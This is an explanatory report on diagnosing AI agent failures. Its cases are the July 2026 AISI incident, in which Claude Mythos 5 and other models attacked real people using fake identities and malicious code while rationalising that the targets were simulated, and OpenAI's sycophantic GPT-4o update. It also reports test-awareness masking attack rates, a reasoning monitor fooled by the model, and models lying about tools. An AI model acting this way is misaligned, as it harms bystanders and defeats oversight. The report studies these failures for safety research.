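Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with leaving the action unchanged, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model. If Canale and Soulis had scored each model by how often it named the same step as the other models, GPT-6 Astra would have come first rather than eighth. Agreement with other models is therefore a poor guide to whether a diagnosis will help fix the run.

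### When a failure needs two mistakes

Testing one step at a time gives misleading totals when mistakes combine. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if one agent picks the wrong Keller and a second agent, which is supposed to check the name, approves the choice. Each agent errs 30% of the time when its step is redrawn, independently of the other. Both erred in the recorded run.

*Causal Agent Replay* handles this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The calculation starts with the chance of failure for each combination of steps that keep their recorded mistake while the others are redrawn:

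| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The choice only | 0.30 |
| The check only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value of a step is the average increase in the chance of failure when its mistake is put back, taken over every order in which the mistakes could be put back. If the choice goes back first, it raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30. If it goes back after the check, it raises the chance from 0.30 to 1. Its share is

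½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.105 + 0.35 = 0.455.

The check has the same share by symmetry. The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the difference between certain failure and the 9% chance of failure that remains when both steps are redrawn.

If the engineer redraws only one step and leaves the other mistake in place, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.30, whichever step is redrawn. Each step therefore appears to account for 0.70, and the two together for 1.40. This total exceeds 0.91, the effect of redrawing both, by 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), which is the chance that both redraws would come out right. In that case either redraw alone would have saved the run, so the single-step method counts the rescue twice. If the run continues normally after the redrawn step, the total rises to 1.61, because redrawing the choice also redraws the check. The effects are then 0.91 for the choice and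 0.70 for the check, and the rule that picks the latest clear effect selects only the check.

*Causal Agent Replay* estimated the shares by simulation in a model with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, and got 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. These estimates are good, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the method has been validated only on two synthetic models with known causes. Real runs are much harder to analyse. A run of 44 steps has about 17.6 trillion combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so the tool has to sample them. Keeping a later action while redrawing an earlier one can also produce nonsense, such as choosing the upper of two rows when the new search returned only one.

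The Shapley value is only one way to measure a share. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) defines an agent's degree of responsibility for a failed plan as the largest possible value of m/k. Here k is the number of actions that must be changed or held fixed to show that the plan could have succeeded, and m is the number of changed actions that belong to that agent. In the refund example, correcting either mistake alone would have saved the plan, so each agent's responsibility is 1. If either mistake alone had been enough to cause the failure, both would need correcting and each agent's responsibility would be ½. An insurer dividing a £64 loss needs shares that add up to the total, but an engineer may care more that fixing either agent would have been enough.

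### Whom the answer serves

One party's step may cause a failure that is best repaired in another party's system and paid for by a third. In Anne's case, the model company's model chose the wrong row, the best place for a repair is probably the vendor's refund tool, and the shop still owes her £64.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes how different parties can be responsible for the same kind of failure. If an AI travel agent proposes a purchase above its spending limit and the system correctly blocks it, the agent is mainly at fault. If a valid accessibility rule is missing from the information the agent works from, whoever supplied that information may be at fault. If two companies'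 records disagree about whether a parcel was shipped, the case may have to stay unresolved.

Models that judge whether an agent or a defect in its task caused a failure can be biased toward one party. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models on this judgement. The best, which could run code and tests, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. Weaker models too often blamed the task and constructed plausible defences of the agent. A vendor that used one of them to sort complaints would usually conclude that its product was not at fault.

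Some failures can't be traced to a single faulty step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation, where harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Suppose the shop has one agent that discounts kettles when stock builds up and another that orders more whenever sales rise. Both follow their instructions, and the shop ends up with a warehouse full of kettles that it sells at a loss. Blaming either agent would be a mistake, because only the combination explains the loss. Better records would help if the trace were missing or confusing, but they wouldn't help here. The same work distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from who authorised that agent to act, and an injured customer may need to know only who authorised it.

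The cause of a failure can also predate the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. The experimenters attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited code. Someone who searched only the steps of the failed run would have wrongly blamed an agent for those failures.

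Responsibility also depends on what each party was supposed to do. *AUDITA* (2026) assigns it based on whether an agent had a duty, broke it and thereby caused the harm. On failures in a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, its responsibility scores had an average error of 0.170, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.408 for causation alone. It did better partly because the reference answers also take duties into account. Honest errors are harder to judge, because an agent can follow every rule and reason consistently but still get the wrong answer. The agent then caused the failure, but it broke a duty only if being wrong counts as a breach.

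This gives the parties a reason to argue about duties before anything goes wrong. The vendor could require in its contract that the shop's staff check every refund. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the decisive step in the next wrong refund would then belong to the employee who approved it, even if the agent was no better at telling one Keller from another.

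## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the most capable AI models can do. In July 2026 it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. To find out why, AISI restarted the worst run and gave the model different facts. Engineers use the same kind of intervention to find an agent's faulty step. Anthropic, which built the model, analysed the incident separately. AISI and Anthropic agree on most of what happened, but not on why Anthropic's newer models do better.

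### Ten runs out of 122

In these tests, an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network called a cyber range. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

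In the worst run, after Mythos 5 failed to reach the data by permitted means, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own.

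AISI's choices made this possible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in released products. Both choices were common practice in such tests. The instructions did not forbid agents to act on the open internet or to deceive people, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

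Some of the prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. An impossible task may well push an agent towards forbidden methods, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that agents also left the test in runs with correct instructions.

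### Restarting the run from an edited summary

AISI wanted to know what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known more about its target. An exact replay could not answer that, and a live rerun could have endangered another stranger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore rebuilt the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They used compaction, a routine step in long agent runs. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there.

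The reproduction had five steps:

1. The researchers cut the original transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and used the normal compaction process to produce a summary.
2. They corrected words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as part of a simulation.
3. They made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. One noted that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation.
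4. They gave the summary to the model and let it work for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up a realistic result for each tool call, based on the original transcripts.
5. Starting from the same summary, they separately asked the model whether the maintainer was real, whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

The team ran 25 continuations with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 edits. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

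Mythos 5 continued in every observed run, even with all 16 edits, but after about four edits it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Continuing in 25 out of 25 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, but the gap between its answers and its actions is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that ruled the maintainer out of scope and told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even so, the order stopped the model in most runs, while a long list of facts about the person it would harm had never stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would normally come from the operator or the user rather than appear in a summary, so the result may not apply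 to ordinary instructions.

The summary may have encouraged the attack. It still included a ranked list of next steps, most of which were part of the attack, so the model read both an order to stop and a plan to continue. The test is still realistic in this respect, because a working agent also carries over its plans through compaction. A bigger problem is that the team corrected words like "persona" in every experiment, so the results don't show how much those words had contributed in July.

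Anthropic ran its own replays. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the targets were real people. Two teams edited the run separately and found similar persistence.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

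### A hundred new scenarios

Restarting one run shows what a model does after it has begun an attack. To find out how often models begin one, the same researchers generated 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

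| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
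| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mostly about scope or harm, and it was the only model that never developed and tested an attack on an outsider. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. OpenAI's later models did, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7% and GPT-6 Astra 32%. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of context before their planned end.

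The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were 100 scenarios repeated three times, and none produced a delivery. If the scenario largely decides the outcome, the upper limit on the delivery rate is closer to 3% than to the figure of about 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

The starting point also makes a large difference. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the July attack when the researchers started them partway through it, but almost never reached delivery in the new scenarios. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because preparation also counted in the restarted run. The rest suggests that a model is much more likely to continue an attack it finds in its own history than to start one. A developer could report a very high or a very low failure rate for the same model, depending on which test it chose.

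### The evidence for motivated reasoning

Throughout the July run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues favour explaining this as what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task acceptably, whatever the evidence. It could also have been an honest mistake.

They asked several models whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 kinds of bad argument in the replies. Mythos 5 used them most often. It frequently cited a file written for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers' projects also contain such files. It sometimes argued that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In some replies it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic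 had released the model that June. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

That last point is weaker than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, a model would almost have to argue badly to answer "simulated" and would have little need to do so to answer "real", so the count of bad arguments partly repeats the count of wrong answers. A fairer test would also include simulated targets and make it convenient for the model to conclude that they were real.

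Anthropic has better evidence from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during one of Anthropic's own tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic researchers showed each tool result from that run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled only 1% of them as real in its reasoning. This comparison isolates the effect of context because the model and the evidence are the same in both cases. Some of that effect may have been reasonable, though, because the original prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and the fresh copies never saw that prompt.

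The bias also seems to grow as an attack goes on. With all 16 edits in place, AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. It answered "simulated" more and more often, though little new evidence justified the change. Opus 5, acting as judge, found that the new tool results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one run.

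None of this shows that the reasoning caused the attack. If Mythos 5 attacked because it had concluded that its targets were simulated, changing that conclusion should have changed its behaviour, but in Anthropic's experiments it usually didn't. When the model was about to commit to uploading the package, evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as without the evidence. Tech Times UK reports that AISI also cannot tell whether the reasoning caused the attack or merely justified a plan already under way.

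The best evidence that a model's reasoning can affect its actions comes from an unreleased Anthropic model that had broken into other companies' systems. In the original run, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They then wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The model always backed off when the opening said the situation was real, never when it said the situation was a simulation, and 14% of the time when the opening was neutral. The reasoning clearly affected what this model did, although text inserted by researchers may influence it more than reasoning it produces itself.

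Mythos 5 responded more to the wording and timing of a message than to what it implied. In every rerun, one line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum, the tendency to continue whatever it was doing, contributes to the biased reasoning. Momentum is also an alternative explanation for some of AISI's results, since it could lead a model to ignore facts about its target without any motive.

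Both teams also relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that nobody would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The company tried to avoid relying on the model's own account by using tools that translate its internal activity into words. The tools found an internal signal that the system was real for 44 of the 234 actions that the model had described as taking place in a simulation. Anthropic calls this result inconclusive, and the tools can produce false descriptions.

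Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the habit arose because training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them complete tasks, but they had no access to details of the training. Anthropic had that access but could not identify a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which is some evidence against the simplest version of AISI's theory.

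### When the model recognises the test

A simulated reproduction can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. The model may attack because it detects that its tools are fake and nobody can get hurt, or it may behave well because it detects that someone is testing its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra's results could overstate the risk. In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so although its attacks broke the rules of the task, its 32% attack rate may be weak evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI left the model out of its main results on the July run for this reason. The same statement appeared in 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in under 10% of each other model's runs.

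Anthropic's newer models illustrate the opposite danger, that a failure may look repaired when it isn't. The attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning and found that this suspicion generally led it not to attack. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall. Because awareness of the test rose sharply as the attack rate fell, the experiment can't separate these explanations, and the lower rate isn't yet proof of a repair.

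There is some evidence of real improvement. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to training, biased reasoning decreased on an evaluation that it had kept out of training. But that evaluation measures how a model reasons, not whether it attacks. Anthropic also built a simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every harmful run, the newer models had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated. These two models scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, so the size of the improvement depends on the test.

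AISI's researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing is real. That seems right, because Mythos 5 made the same statement in July about a living person. Such behaviour helps to establish that a danger exists, but doesn't give customers a rate for comparing two models.

### What each party had to explain

At least two changes would each have been enough to protect outsiders in the July incident. No outsider would have been at risk if the internet had been off, and a model that kept to its task would have left outsiders alone even with the internet on. Each organisation could therefore truthfully blame the other, and each at first had a reason to.

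Anthropic's early explanations emphasised the test set-up. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents of its own and described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. When AISI announced its incident the following week, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted an Anthropic statement about the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. By September, Anthropic attributed its own three incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty set-up. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

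AISI had chosen to leave internet access on. It said so plainly in its August report and listed its own decisions among the causes of the incident, but its October report deals almost entirely with the model.

Anthropic and AISI both published their analyses of the July run on 23 October. XenoSpectrum compares them and finds that both rank Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model and newer models as much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, whereas AISI does not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic sells the newer models, so it has the stronger commercial reason to prefer its explanation, but it also has the training records that might eventually settle the question.

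Accounts of the other runs also differ, though less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic examined eight of them and found that in six, Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. AISI had reported in August that no agent attacked its systems. Both statements could be true if the computer was part of the exercise, but the difference shows why it is useful to have a second party review the runs.

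### Who could read the transcripts

The transcripts contained personal details of people who had never agreed to take part, and information about AISI's tests. The two organisations agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted copies. Järviniemi and colleagues used the full versions for all their results. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, for METR's own review.

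The arrangement protects the maintainer but limits what everyone else can check. In its published summary, AISI replaced the names and removed many details, including information about the maintainer's profile and recent activity. Readers need those details to judge whether the model's conclusion was unreasonable. At least until METR reports, the public has to trust two organisations that both had something to explain.

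Anthropic disclosed more about its own incidents. It published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded the package, and it signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR.

This cooperation is voluntary. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to AISI beforehand. AISI did eventually test Mythos 5.1, since its October results include the model. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the simulated attack test before its public release (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

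### The incident that Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic had found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. All three came from tests that one outside partner had built. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One incident was the run that uploaded the package. In another, the unreleased model broke into neighbouring systems after its target shut down. In the third, four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

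To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent carry out the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed this only in August, while assembling material for METR's outside review. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

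Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it does not prove that there were no others. At the usual 95% level, the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. The known incidents may also have been easier to find, because the company already knew what they looked like. Having Claude review Claude creates a further difficulty. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning classified the Mythos 5 incident as harmless, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.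 The wider search did catch that incident, so it avoided the same error in that case.

Agents from developers other than Anthropic also left their tests. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents in 2026 involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

### Repairs to the test environment

AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by then the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reconsidered how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI had also promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should catch mistakes like the one in July's prompts.

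These changes protect bystanders without altering Mythos 5, but they also make the tests less like a real attack. AISI had left internet access on to measure what a model could do with an attacker's resources.

Anthropic checked whether its own safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Anthropic has since added tests to its pre-release checks, including a badly configured challenge with no permitted solution.

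An easier repair is to let the agent give up. Anthropic changed the instructions for its unreleased model so that it could end the task, without penalty, if it judged the environment broken. The model took this option within four turns every time it was restarted at the point where its target had shut down. When it was restarted later, while it was already debating whether the internet around it was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

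## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise users excessively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Training had rewarded the model for this behaviour, and there was no serving fault like Anthropic's. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it.

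OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), which reminded him of a good outage postmortem. According to the longer post, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

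### How thumbs-up ratings entered the training

To make an update, OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers with several reward signals. These cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used fresher training data and changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

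An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal based on users' reactions gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is (1 − w) × primary + w × new, where w is the total weight on new signals. The engineers test two such signals separately, each with weight 0.2, and then combine them.

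| New signals | Weight w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours honesty with either signal alone but favours flattery with both, although the primary signal is unchanged. A team that tested each change separately would therefore approve both.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked on an investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report more firmly that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and measure the difference. None of these accounts reports such an experiment, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.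 The role of memory is even less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might try to cause. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

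The company then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The favourite was a candidate version known internally as HH. Four employees told the investigation that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups. A good result could mean that the answers were better, or only that the model had learned what earns a thumbs-up. People also rate an answer when they read it, so someone encouraged in a bad decision may be pleased that day and regret it a month later.

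Experienced staff also chatted with each candidate before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI launched HH anyway, because the evidence from users was positive and the staff's objection was subjective. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on how specific the objection was, which bears on what OpenAI knew when it released the update. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the investigation that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results.

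### A repair in two stages

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery without changing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

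The previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to a version before GG because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The withdrawal removed the worst of the flattery, but the new default still had a known tendency to flatter. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but it had no established figure to compare before and after because its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

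OpenAI promised to add such tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to explain the known limitations of small updates. The second promise most directly addresses the April failure, because someone had noticed the problem but good A/B results seemed to outweigh the warning.

### Why outsiders could not rerun it

Like Claude's drops in quality, a rise in sycophancy has to be measured as a change in a rate, over many conversations with both versions. Suppose the old version endorses a bad business plan 50% of the time and the new one 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

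n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

conversations with each version. ChatGPT's users had only a few days in which to hold them. Once the release was complete they had only the new version, and after the withdrawal they had only the old one.

The failure is harder to reproduce in long conversations. The model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so early flattery can shape a conversation for hours. After a family sued in August 2025 over their son's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. To recreate what one person experienced, an investigator would need the whole conversation, which is normally the only part the user has, along with anything the chatbot remembered from earlier ones, the system prompt of that day and the exact version of the model.

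Heavy use may also matter. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

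OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use before releasing it. Its researchers described an early form, "production evaluations", in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the full method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one after a user's message and discard the rest.
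2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model mark each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. If it marks k of n replies, the forecast rate is (k + ½)/(n + 1), where the added half prevents a forecast of exactly zero.
5. After release, apply the same marking to real conversations and compare.

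Given the question about the cereal cafe, for instance, the candidate would write its own verdict, and the marker would judge whether it was flattery. This is statistical reproduction with a realistic mix of requests, which a hand-written test set lacks. The replayed conversations also look real to the model. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it labelled nearly all of the conventional tests correctly.

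OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

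Some errors were much larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four of the behaviours. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
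| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replay correctly predicted the threefold rise in the first row. But sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours, and for the two closest to it, in the last two rows, assuming no change gave a better forecast. Across all 20, replay did no better overall than that assumption. The researchers had also improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out, though they finalised these forecasts before looking at the results.

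Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live service. Replay also regenerates only one reply. If a user has exchanged 40 messages with an older, less flattering model, the candidate model's flattery has had no effect on the conversation before that reply. Replay could therefore miss harm that builds up slowly, although early experiments with several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

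Replay would probably have shown that HH flattered people more than GG did, because the change was obvious in single replies, but only if someone had told the marker to look for flattery. Replay would have been less useful for judging GG if OpenAI had compared each update only with the one before, because a tendency that grows a little with every release can go unnoticed through many such comparisons.

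Rare failures are also out of reach, since the method cannot be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers removed identifying details, published only totals and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, business customers' conversations and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for their most painful subjects, so the sample may miss some of the conversations where sycophancy does the most harm. Including temporary chats would mean reading conversations that people had asked OpenAI not to keep for this purpose.

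Outsiders can use a weaker version. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. However, about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they provide little evidence about what happens after hours of talk. Public conversations also can't help with a model that has been retired.

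### Users who missed the old model

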